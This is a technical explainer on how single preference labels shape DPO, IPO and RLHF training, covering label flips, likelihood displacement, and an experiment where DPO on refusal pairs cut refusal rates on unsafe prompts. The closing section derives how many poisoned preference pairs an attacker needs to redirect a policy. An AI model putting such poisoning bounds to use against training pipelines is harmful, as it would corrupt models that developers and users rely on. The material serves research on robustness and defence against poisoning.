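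At β = 0.1, a flip moves DPO's solution ten times as far as SFT's, even though it changes the DPO gradient only a tenth as much. This is because DPO's loss is much flatter. Its curvature along the log-odds is $\beta^2np(1-p)$, against $np(1-p)$ for SFT, which makes it a hundred times smaller. The distance the solution moves is roughly the change in gradient divided by the curvature, so it is ten times larger for DPO. DPO also takes longer to reach its solution, so a short training run may show much less of the difference.

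Removing a vote has less effect than flipping it, and the difference depends on which side the vote was on. Removing one of A's votes shifts the DPO log-odds by about $1/(\beta np)$, and removing one of B's shifts them by about $1/(\beta n(1-p))$. These two shifts add up to the effect of a flip. If A has 99 votes and B has one, the DPO log-odds are about 46. Removing one of A's votes changes them by 0.1, while removing B's only vote makes them infinite.

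The number of comparisons matters as much as β. Suppose only four annotators see the pair and they split two to two. Flipping one label makes the split three to one, and the DPO and RLHF odds go from even to $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. The SFT probability goes from 0.50 to 0.75.

The quantity $np(1-p)$ is the statistical information that the votes provide about the reward gap. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study the general case, where a DPO policy has many parameters and this number becomes a matrix that depends on which pairs annotators compare. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the RLHF optimum, and the choice of pairs affects both bounds only through that matrix. Their proofs assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can represent the optimum. They use the result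 to choose which pairs to have labeled, but the matrix also roughly indicates where a single label has a large effect, which is wherever the rest of the data provide little information.

### When every annotator agrees

Many preference datasets have just one label per pair, so every pair in them is unanimous. For these pairs, the formula for DPO has no finite optimum. If A wins all 100 votes, for example, the loss $-100\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows. In the limit, the policy never writes B, whatever the value of β.

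Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this the main argument for IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They point out that β constrains the policy less as preferences become more certain. This can happen even when the true preference is uncertain. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and the exact DPO solution for those three labels then gives B zero probability.

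An unrestricted reward model has the same problem in theory, since unanimous labels push its reward gap toward infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice because developers regularize reward models, which therefore underfit unanimous labels. If the reward model stops at a gap of 5, the RLHF policy produces B 0.7% of the time at β = 1 and 27% of the time at β = 5, so β still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection. Stopping training early can partly replace it, but the result then depends on when training stops.

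IPO keeps a finite optimum by design. Write τ for its regularization strength, the coefficient that appears as β in the IPO loss, and ρ for the log-odds of A against B relative to the reference model. Each vote for A pulls ρ towards $\frac{1}{2\tau}$ and each vote for B pulls it towards $-\frac{1}{2\tau}$. Because the loss is squared, the optimum is the average of these targets:

$$\rho=p\cdot\frac{1}{2\tau}-(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2\tau}=\frac{2p-1}{2\tau}.$$

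With unanimous votes this is $\frac{1}{2\tau}$, or 5 at τ = 0.1. The table gives P(A) for each method in the worked example, with β and τ both at 0.1.

| Votes for A out of 100 | SFT | DPO and RLHF | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 59 | 0.59 | 0.974 | 0.711 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.983 | 0.731 |
| 99 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | 0.9926 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.9933 |

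One flip moves the IPO log-odds by exactly $\frac{1}{n\tau}$, which is 0.1 here, at any vote share. At an even split, that is more than SFT's 0.04 but only a quarter of DPO's shift, and the gap with DPO is much larger near unanimity. IPO's shift stays constant because IPO maximizes the policy's average chance of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1, whereas RLHF and DPO maximize a reward that can grow without limit.

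Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the theory by training very small policies with three possible responses. In one dataset, each pair of responses appeared once, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the top response at every regularization strength τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ rose. They add that DPO drives the probability of a response to zero if it never wins a comparison. When the dataset is small and the number of possible responses is huge, many responses appear only once, so losing one comparison is enough for DPO to drive a response's probability to zero.

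### A reference model that disagrees with the annotators

The equality between DPO and RLHF in the worked example holds more generally. Rafailov and colleagues derived it for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that it also holds for other annotators, as long as some finite set of rewards fits their labels best. The policy and the reward model must still be free to take any form.

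Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equality needs a further condition. On their account, DPO and RLHF share an objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy ranks the chosen response above the rejected one for every pair. Let $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response against the rejected one, and $\Delta r$ the true reward gap. The condition is then

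$$\delta_{\text{ref}}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

The condition fails when the reference model gives the chosen response a probability so much lower than the rejected one's that the reward can't make up the difference. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset violate the condition, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1.

The worked example is a counterexample to the claim. Suppose the reference model writes A only 1% of the time, so $\delta_{\text{ref}}=-4.60$, and A wins 60 votes. The reward gap adds 4.05 to the log-odds, so the condition fails. DPO and RLHF still give the same answer, P(A) = 0.37, and one flip lowers it to 0.28 for both. Both favour B before and after the flip, which is optimal under the RLHF objective when the reference model favours B so strongly.

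Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not their condition does. Their proof that the condition is necessary relies on unanimous labels. With such labels, raising the margin always lowers the DPO loss, so DPO never settles at the RLHF optimum, whether or not the reference model agrees with the annotators. The problem does not arise if A wins some comparisons and B wins others, in Bradley–Terry proportions.

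The 45.5% is still useful as an estimate of how often the ideal policy would keep preferring the rejected text, but it may be too high. Yang and colleagues report an average $\Delta r/\beta$ of 0.20, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is an average reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, that gap implies a preference of only 50.5%, so their reward scores were probably on a different scale from the one the formula needs. A 95% preference requires a gap of about 3, which would add 30 to the log-odds. That is a large shift even compared with the reference model's standard deviation of about 47.

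They also deliberately spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was between 15% and 17%, against 24% to 28% for their own loss, which adds a margin. This is good evidence that a bad reference model hurts DPO. The experiment doesn't test DPO's equality with RLHF, because they compared DPO only with their own loss.

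### Models that cannot represent every answer

A policy over two responses can fit any vote if P(A) can take any value. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so improving its fit to one pair can worsen its fit to another. The solution then depends on how often each pair appears in the data, even if every label is correct.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns the responses probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the second response more likely makes the first less likely. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

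The labels come from a Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, and only the number of comparisons per pair changes. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO ends at θ = −0.43, where the model writes the best response 48% of the time and the average reward rises to 1.17. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair, DPO ends at θ = 0.40. The model then writes the best response 21% of the time, less than before training, and the average reward falls to 0.895. IPO moves θ in the same wrong direction but not as far, and its average reward is 0.969.

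The many comparisons between the first and third responses push θ up, because the first is better than the third. The policy can't fit them without also demoting the second response, which is the best of the three. If the other two pairs have five comparisons each, DPO starts to favour the first response over the second once the first and third have been compared about 18 times. Past that point, another truthful label preferring the first response to the third makes the policy worse.

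RLHF avoids this problem if its reward model can score each response separately. Given enough labels, the reward model learns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from either dataset, and reinforcement learning then moves θ in the right direction. The two-stage procedure alone doesn't guarantee this. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO do equally well if the reward model and the policy's log-ratios can represent exactly the same reward functions and the true reward isn't one of them. If one of the two is more flexible but neither can represent the true reward, either method can do better.

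In practice the policy may be more limited than the reward model, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the form of the task. A reward model scores a finished response. A DPO policy has to express the same judgement through the probability of each next token, and each of those probabilities must reflect all the ways the reference model might continue and the reward each would earn. Even a simple reward can therefore require complicated token probabilities.

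The experiments tested the effect of limited models using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and a safety dataset, with three random seeds per run. The policy was weakened by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with a perfect reward model and a weakened policy. An online form of DPO, which collects new comparisons on the policy's own responses during training, did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. These experiments are small and measure average quality, but their results fit the theory. In a further test with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, a reward model began to outperform the rewards implied by a DPO policy as the data became scarcer.

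*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also finds that the exact DPO solution depends on the make-up of the dataset. DPO adds probability to responses that are more common among the chosen texts than among the rejected ones, and the resulting policy may be far from the RLHF policy. The effect of one comparison therefore depends on the other comparisons in the dataset, including those between different responses.

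### Unfinished training and responses nobody compared

Exact solutions also assume that training converges. A DPO policy with a small β has to shift much more than a reward model to fit the same votes, so if training stops early, the policy will probably be well short of its optimum, with each label having less influence than the formula predicts.

RLHF can also fail to reach the exact solution, because the policy has to sample a response before training can reinforce it. If the reference model generates A once in a million attempts, the policy may never become more likely to generate A, even where the exact solution would make A the most likely response.

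Responses that no annotator compared cause a further gap between theory and practice. If we add a third response, C, to the worked example, have the reference model write each response a third of the time, and keep the same 60 votes for A over B, DPO does not constrain P(C). Its loss depends only on the ratio of P(A) to P(B), and is lowest when that ratio is about 58 to 1. A policy that writes C 1% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes it 99% of the time, as long as both split the rest between A and B in that ratio. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, with infinitely many solutions.

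A reward model has to give C some score, and reinforcement learning then acts on it. If the score is halfway between those of A and B, the optimal policy writes C about 11% of the time. If it is 0.5 above A's, the policy writes C more than 99% of the time. The votes support neither number. If the rewards were independent entries in a table, C's score would be undetermined, just as its probability is under DPO, so the score comes from how the network generalizes from other texts. This can help if C resembles responses that annotators liked elsewhere. It also means that one label on A and B can change how often the policy writes C by slightly changing C's score. Under DPO, the same label can change P(C) through the parameters that the responses share.

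### Near-certain preferences

Sometimes the data do determine the preference between two responses that nobody compared, through a third response that annotators compared with both. Suppose that annotators never see A and B together. They compare each of them with C 100 times, and A wins 99 of its comparisons and B wins 98. Bradley–Terry obtains the missing preference by subtracting one reward gap from the other:

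$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{0.99}{0.01}-\log\frac{0.98}{0.02}\right)=\sigma(4.60-3.89)\approx0.67.$$

Flipping one label so that A also wins 98 comparisons lowers the predicted preference for A over B from 67% to 50%, even though that label compared A with C. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, DPO and fully optimized RLHF magnify this change. The trained model goes from producing A about 1,100 times as often as B to producing both equally often. SFT changes little, because the ratio of A to B in the chosen responses only goes from 99:98 to 98:98.

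The effect is large because the win rates are extreme. If A had won 60 of its comparisons with C and B had won 59, one flip would have moved the prediction only from 51% to 50%. The reward gap changes by 0.04 between 50 and 51 wins, but by 0.70 between 98 and 99.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) analyses this sensitivity in general. Its main example uses the same vote shares, but the change comes from training rather than from a label. Two models learn the preference for A over C with errors of about 1% in opposite directions, one at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. The paper's formula then gives a preference for A over B of 99.5% in the first model and 50% in the second. (The paper prints 96% for the first, apparently an arithmetic slip.) At the original vote shares, a small change in the preference for A over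 C changes the inferred preference for A over B by about 22 times as much.

If the two known preferences were equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the area of the sensitive region implies a magnification of more than two in about 7% of cases and more than ten in about 0.3%. Real preferences aren't spread evenly, though, and training on one label per pair pushes a model's predictions towards 0 and 1, where the sensitive cases lie. Replacing the logistic curve with another smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1 wouldn't remove the problem. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that, for any limit, every such model has points where the magnification exceeds it.

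IPO avoids this problem here because its log-odds rise in proportion to the vote share. At τ = 0.1, the flipped label changes the odds of A against B from about 1.1:1 to 1:1. Comparing A with B directly also helps. If ten annotators did so and split evenly, their votes would carry nearly four times as much information about the reward gap between A and B as the 200 comparisons with C.

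## How an update on one pair changes other responses

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that the pair does not contain. Write $g_i$ for the direction $g$ of pair $i$ and $m_i$ for its margin. A DPO step on pair $i$ moves the parameters by $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,g_i$. The margin of pair $j$ has the gradient $\beta g_j$, so for a small step it changes by

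$$\Delta m_j\approx\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_i)\;g_j^{\top}g_i.$$

The inner product $g_j^{\top}g_i$ is positive when training on the two pairs changes the parameters in similar ways and negative when the changes conflict. Training on a pair that favours politeness to professors will probably raise the margin of a pair that favours politeness to employers. The inner product is the same in both directions, so any difference between the pairs' effects on each other comes from the weight. If one pair has a margin of −5 and the other a margin of 5, a step on the first changes the second's margin about 150 times as much as a step on the second changes the first's.

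Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, work out what the inner product depends on in a simplified model with one-token responses. The effect of pair $i$ on the log-probability of pair $j$'s chosen token is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings (the vectors from which the network computes its next-token probabilities) times a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Suppose pair $j$'s chosen token is "Yes", and the model gives "Yes" 60%, "No" 30% and "Never" 5% at pair $j$'s prompt. If pair $i$ prefers "Yes" to "No", the coefficient is 0.7, and flipping pair $i$'s label makes it −0.7. If pair $i$ instead prefers "No" to "Never", the coefficient is −0.25, so pair $i$ makes "Yes" less likely even though it doesn't contain "Yes", provided the two embeddings point in broadly the same direction.

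### Three factors behind the change

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one step into three factors. For a one-token response, a step on prompt $x_u$ with target $y_u$ changes the log-probabilities at another prompt $x_o$ by

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u).$$

This expression is easiest to read from right to left. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the scores that the model converts to probabilities. For SFT, it equals the model's current probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the target token. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how an update on one prompt changes the logits at the other. It consists of inner products of the logits' gradients at the two prompts, so it is large when the network treats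 them as similar. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting an average, which is needed because the probabilities must sum to 1. In Ren and Sutherland's introductory example, training a network on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability it assigns to "4" when given a 9, because the two digits look alike.

For longer responses, the formula sums over tokens, and $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the text so far as well as the prompt. To see how learning one reply affects other replies to the same prompt, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Early in SFT, the rejected replies became more likely, although SFT never trains on them, and so did ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen replies. Both became less likely later, as the chosen replies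 took up more of the probability. But the chosen reply to one training prompt kept becoming more likely throughout SFT as a reply to a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations in which a model answers one question with material from the answer to another.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses the same decomposition to study how training on one prompt affects another. It applies the decomposition only to the first token of the response to keep the calculation manageable.

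DPO trains on two texts, so its formula has two terms:

$$\Delta\log\pi\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\big(\mathcal{K}_w\mathcal{G}_w-\mathcal{K}_l\mathcal{G}_l\big).$$

$\mathcal{G}_w$ and $\mathcal{G}_l$ are the SFT gradients for the chosen and rejected replies, each multiplied by the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. In the DPO runs, rephrasings of both chosen and rejected replies lost probability, and eventually the chosen replies did too. Rephrasings of chosen replies lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones, so the preference for chosen over rejected replies extended to similar texts.

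### The squeezing effect

To see where the probability can go, suppose a model has four possible responses and writes A 80% of the time, B 15%, C 4% and D 1%. A step that pushes D down adds a multiple of $p-e_D$ to the logits, where $p$ is the vector of current probabilities and $e_D$ has a 1 for D and zeros elsewhere. If the multiple is 1, which is far larger than in real training, the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.80, 0.15 and 0.04, and D's falls by 0.99. The table gives the resulting probabilities and those from an equal push on A.

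| Response | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

D could lose at most one percentage point, so most of A's nine-point gain comes from B and C. Pushing D down raises every other response's logit in proportion to that response's current probability, so the most likely response gains most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the response pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. Whether the remaining responses lose probability depends on how uneven the distribution is, and language models' distributions are usually very uneven.

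DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can cancel the squeeze. If B is chosen, D is rejected and only the output layer is trainable, the $p$ terms cancel and the logits change by $e_B-e_D$. B's probability rises to 33%, and A stays exactly 20 times as likely as C. The squeeze returns when the two pushes act in different contexts. In real pairs, this happens after the first word that differs, because the model then predicts each reply's next token from different preceding text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but leave the full interaction between the two pushes to later work.

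Their experiments fit the squeezing account. At each position in the chosen replies, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The average total for a reply rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while almost every other response they tracked became less likely. Because these tokens all follow prefixes of the chosen reply, the measurement shows that the top token at each position became more likely, but not which complete responses did. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that take images as well as text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well but that still contribute a large, noisy gradient.

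### When the chosen response becomes less likely

A step on a pair can even lower the probability of its own chosen response. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, so that $g=u_w-u_l$. The step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$u_w^{\top}(u_w-u_l)=\|u_w\|^2-u_w^{\top}u_l,$$

which is negative whenever $u_w^{\top}u_l$ exceeds $\|u_w\|^2$. Suppose $u_w$ has length 1, $u_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Then the chosen response changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −2.8, in the same units, so the margin still grows by 2.6.

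Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To rule out complicated causes, they trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings such as "yes".

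These figures measure the largest fall between any two points in training, so they can overstate the final drop. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but after 100 steps variants of "No" had gained the most. In Gemma-2B, "No" dropped from 0.65 to 0.44 at one stage but ended about 0.84 above where it began. Displacement was therefore temporary in some of these runs, and whether the model said the opposite of what its one example taught depended on when training stopped.

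Computing $u_w^{\top}u_l$ for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper substitute, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=H_w^{\top}H_l-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. It has the same form as the condition above, with embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation simplifies: it sets to 1 a set of coefficients of which about 69% are positive in practice.

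The CHES score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each subset. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the losses. However, CHES partly measures length. Nearly all the embeddings have positive inner products, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score.

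### A refusal experiment

Displacement matters most when the alternative to the chosen response is harmful. Razin and colleagues tested this with two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two responses to each from the model being trained, and used a judge model to rank refusals above compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO for one epoch on 85% of the prompts.

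DPO reduced the share of training prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share that Gemma-2B-IT refused from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. No label in the data favoured compliance over refusal. But in most pairs DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and the two were so similar that compliance became more likely.

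When the researchers then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose above their starting level instead of falling. Most of the discarded pairs had two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either kind alone also reduced refusals. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs still prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping more brought it back.

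Filtering to 5% of the training set, about 18 pairs, also shortened training from about 12 batches to less than one. A shorter run could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose, so the choice of pairs probably mattered. Training on a random 5% would show how much it mattered.

### The gradient of the rejected response

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, attribute the falling probability of chosen responses to an imbalance between the chosen and rejected terms of the DPO gradient. They argue that the rejected term, $\nabla\pi(y_l)/\pi(y_l)$, becomes extremely large as $\pi(y_l)$ approaches zero. Because the two responses share tokens, a large update that lowers the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one.

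The imbalance is smaller than this suggests, because $\nabla\pi(y_l)$ shrinks along with $\pi(y_l)$ and their ratio stays bounded. In the four-response model, the gradient of D's log-probability with respect to the logits has length 1.28, compared with 0.25 for A, and cannot exceed 1.41. The unlikely response D therefore gets a push about five times as strong as the very likely response A. The push stays near full strength however unlikely the response becomes, and only DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ eventually reduces it.

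Xiao and colleagues propose a different loss, also called InfoPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoPO}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The chosen response has a weight of 1 throughout, as in SFT. The rejected response's weight is its current probability divided by its reference probability. This ratio starts at 1 and drops to 0.007 when its log reaches −5. On Mistral-7B, the chosen responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO.

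The same ratio could make InfoPO more sensitive to a wrong label. Suppose an annotator marks the polite email as rejected, and the rest of the data raise its log-ratio to 5. The push against the polite email then has a weight of 148, and this weight grows as the email becomes more likely. Under DPO, the weight on a pair cannot exceed β. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, would limit the damage.

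### Gradients that concentrate on hard pairs

During training on many pairs, each pair's margin changes according to the sum of all these cross-effects. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) writes out this sum for DPO and observes that pairs the model has already learned contribute almost nothing to it. If 95 of 100 pairs have a margin of 5 and the other five have a margin of zero, those five account for 80% of the total weight.

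A learned pair has little weight in the update, so even a slight conflict with the hard pairs can reduce its margin. In this example, if all the gradients have the same length and the learned pairs don't affect each other, a learned pair loses margin once the average cosine between its gradient and those of the hard pairs drops below about −0.003. The pair's weight grows as its margin shrinks, so the margin eventually stops shrinking. With an average cosine of −0.01 and the hard pairs' margins held at zero, it would settle at about 3.7. A hard pair may be hard because its label is wrong, in which case the learned pair loses margin because of a labeling error.

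Xu and colleagues call a larger version of this effect "margin collapse" and looked for it by varying γ, the strength of the push on the rejected response, where γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. Accuracy on 50 hard mathematics examples was 97% at γ = 0.5 and 87% at γ = 0.75, but ordinary DPO ranged from 82% to 98% across three random seeds, so the difference could be noise. On Mistral-7B, accuracy fell steadily from 98% at γ = 0.25 to 83% at γ = 1. On the easier GSM8K problems, every positive γ gave 100%, which is consistent with collapse requiring hard examples. Changing γ also changes each pair's own gradient, so these results don't isolate interference between pairs.

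The measured margins are another hint that updates on one pair affect others. After 2,000 steps of DPO at β = 0.1, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities had reached 1,540. Unless the reference model had a similar gap, this corresponds to a scaled margin of roughly 154, where a pair's weight is about $10^{-67}$. Training on one pair alone would effectively never produce a margin that large. Most of the growth probably came from updates on other pairs and from the Adam optimizer, which scales up small gradients.

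### Reinforcement learning pushes on what the policy writes

The first-order rule also applies to a reward model, with gradients of scores in place of gradients of log-probabilities. A training step on one comparison raises or lowers the scores of other texts that the network represents similarly. In RLHF, those scores affect the policy only through the responses it samples, which changes the squeezing effect.

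In the four-response model, suppose a new label lowers D's reward by 1. The policy writes D only 1% of the time, so a basic reinforcement learning step changes the logits by $0.01\,(p-e_D)$ on average. This change has the same direction as the direct push on D in the table but is a hundredth of the size, and it shrinks further as D becomes rarer. If the label lowers A's reward instead, the logits change about 16 times as much, because the policy writes A 80 times as often, though a single push on A is only about a fifth as strong as one on D. Ren and Sutherland also note that PPO avoids large pushes against responses that are already unlikely, although their analysis doesn't directly cover RLHF.

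Reinforcement learning still has side effects, because updates on sampled responses also change shared parameters. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the three-factor analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several attempts at the same prompt against each other. The training responses change at every iteration, so the thesis defines an influence score for individual tokens that can identify harmful tokens before the update.

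### On-policy pairs, an SFT term and IPO

Ren and Sutherland's analysis suggests running DPO on the model's own responses. A rejected response that the model samples is usually one it considers likely, and pushing down the most likely response raises the probability of every other response (see the table's last column). They tested the idea indirectly by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected replies, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model lost slightly more often than it won against one trained by SFT on chosen replies alone. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% judged by Claude 3 Haiku.

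The pairs in the refusal experiment were on-policy, yet they caused severe displacement. Razin and colleagues got better results with pairs written by other models, each containing one refusal and one compliant answer. With those pairs, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals did not decline, though a learning rate five times lower may account for part of the difference. Sampling both responses from the model being trained makes the rejected response more likely, which weakens the squeeze, but it also tends to make the two responses similar, which strengthens displacement. On-policy data seems to help only if the two responses differ in the behavior being trained.

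Adding an SFT term with coefficient λ raises the chosen response's log-probability at a rate of $\lambda\|u_w\|^2$. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 2, a λ above 0.01 would keep it from falling on the first step at β = 0.1. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did, even though the researchers picked λ for the highest refusal rate. The term does not protect other good responses to the same prompt. Xiao and colleagues note that earlier work found that adding an SFT term worked well on mathematics but poorly on chat benchmarks.

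IPO shares DPO's direction $g$, so a single small step raises and lowers the probabilities of the same responses under either loss. The choice between them affects only how far training goes. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-prompt experiments with IPO, and the table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability under each loss.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
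| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

The falls in probability are mostly smaller under IPO, but the IPO runs used a tenth of the learning rate because higher rates were unstable, so the loss itself may explain little of the difference. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" to nearly zero at some point under both losses. IPO's finite target for the margin should matter more in long runs. In Xu and colleagues' 2,000-step comparison, IPO's margin stayed near the target of 5 while DPO's passed 1,500, so side effects had far less room to build up under IPO.

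## Proofs about how many comparisons it takes to redirect a policy

Another measure of influence is the smallest number of changes to the dataset that would make training end at a chosen policy, called the target. Each change either adds a comparison or swaps the labels on an existing one. If changing ten comparisons is enough to redirect the policy, each of them has a large influence.

The proofs cover log-linear policies. Each prompt and response has a fixed vector of features $\psi(x,y)$, of length at most 1, and training adjusts only the parameters $\theta$ in

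$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta^{\top}\psi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta^{\top}\psi(x,y'))}.$$

The reward models are linear, $r_\omega(x,y)=\omega^{\top}\psi(x,y)$. If $\Delta\psi$ denotes the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, the reward model's margin is $\omega^{\top}\Delta\psi$. The DPO margin is $m=\beta\,\Delta\psi^{\top}(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, because the policy's normalizing denominator is the same for both responses and cancels. Both methods therefore amount to logistic regression on feature differences, which *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) proves for RLHF with linear rewards.

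### Adding new pairs

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many pairs an attacker must add to redirect a policy. They include a penalty in each loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ for DPO and $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$ for the reward model, so that each has a single finite optimum.

Take DPO with no data except the attacker's, and write $\theta^\dagger$ for the target parameters and $D$ for their distance from $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. At the optimum, the pull of the pairs balances the penalty:

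$$\sum_i\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta\psi_i=\lambda(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ gives $\sum_i m_i\,\sigma(-m_i)=\lambda D^2$. A pair with a small margin $m_i$ contributes little to the sum, and so does a pair with a large margin, because its weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ is close to zero. The most a pair can contribute is about 0.278, at a margin of 1.28. The attacker therefore needs at least $\lambda D^2/0.278$ pairs, or about $3.6\,\lambda D^2$. This number, rounded up, is enough if the pairs are identical and their feature differences point in the direction of $\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and have the right length. For a reward model with target parameters $\omega^\dagger$, the same argument gives $3.6\,\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2$.

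These counts assume that the attacker can write two responses with any feature difference they like. This is a strong assumption, because real text may not contain a pair with the difference the attack needs. Without a KL penalty, for example, the policy picks the response with the highest reward, so only the ranking of rewards matters. One added pair can then determine the model's answer to every prompt, as long as the pair's feature difference points along a reward vector that ranks all the target's answers first.

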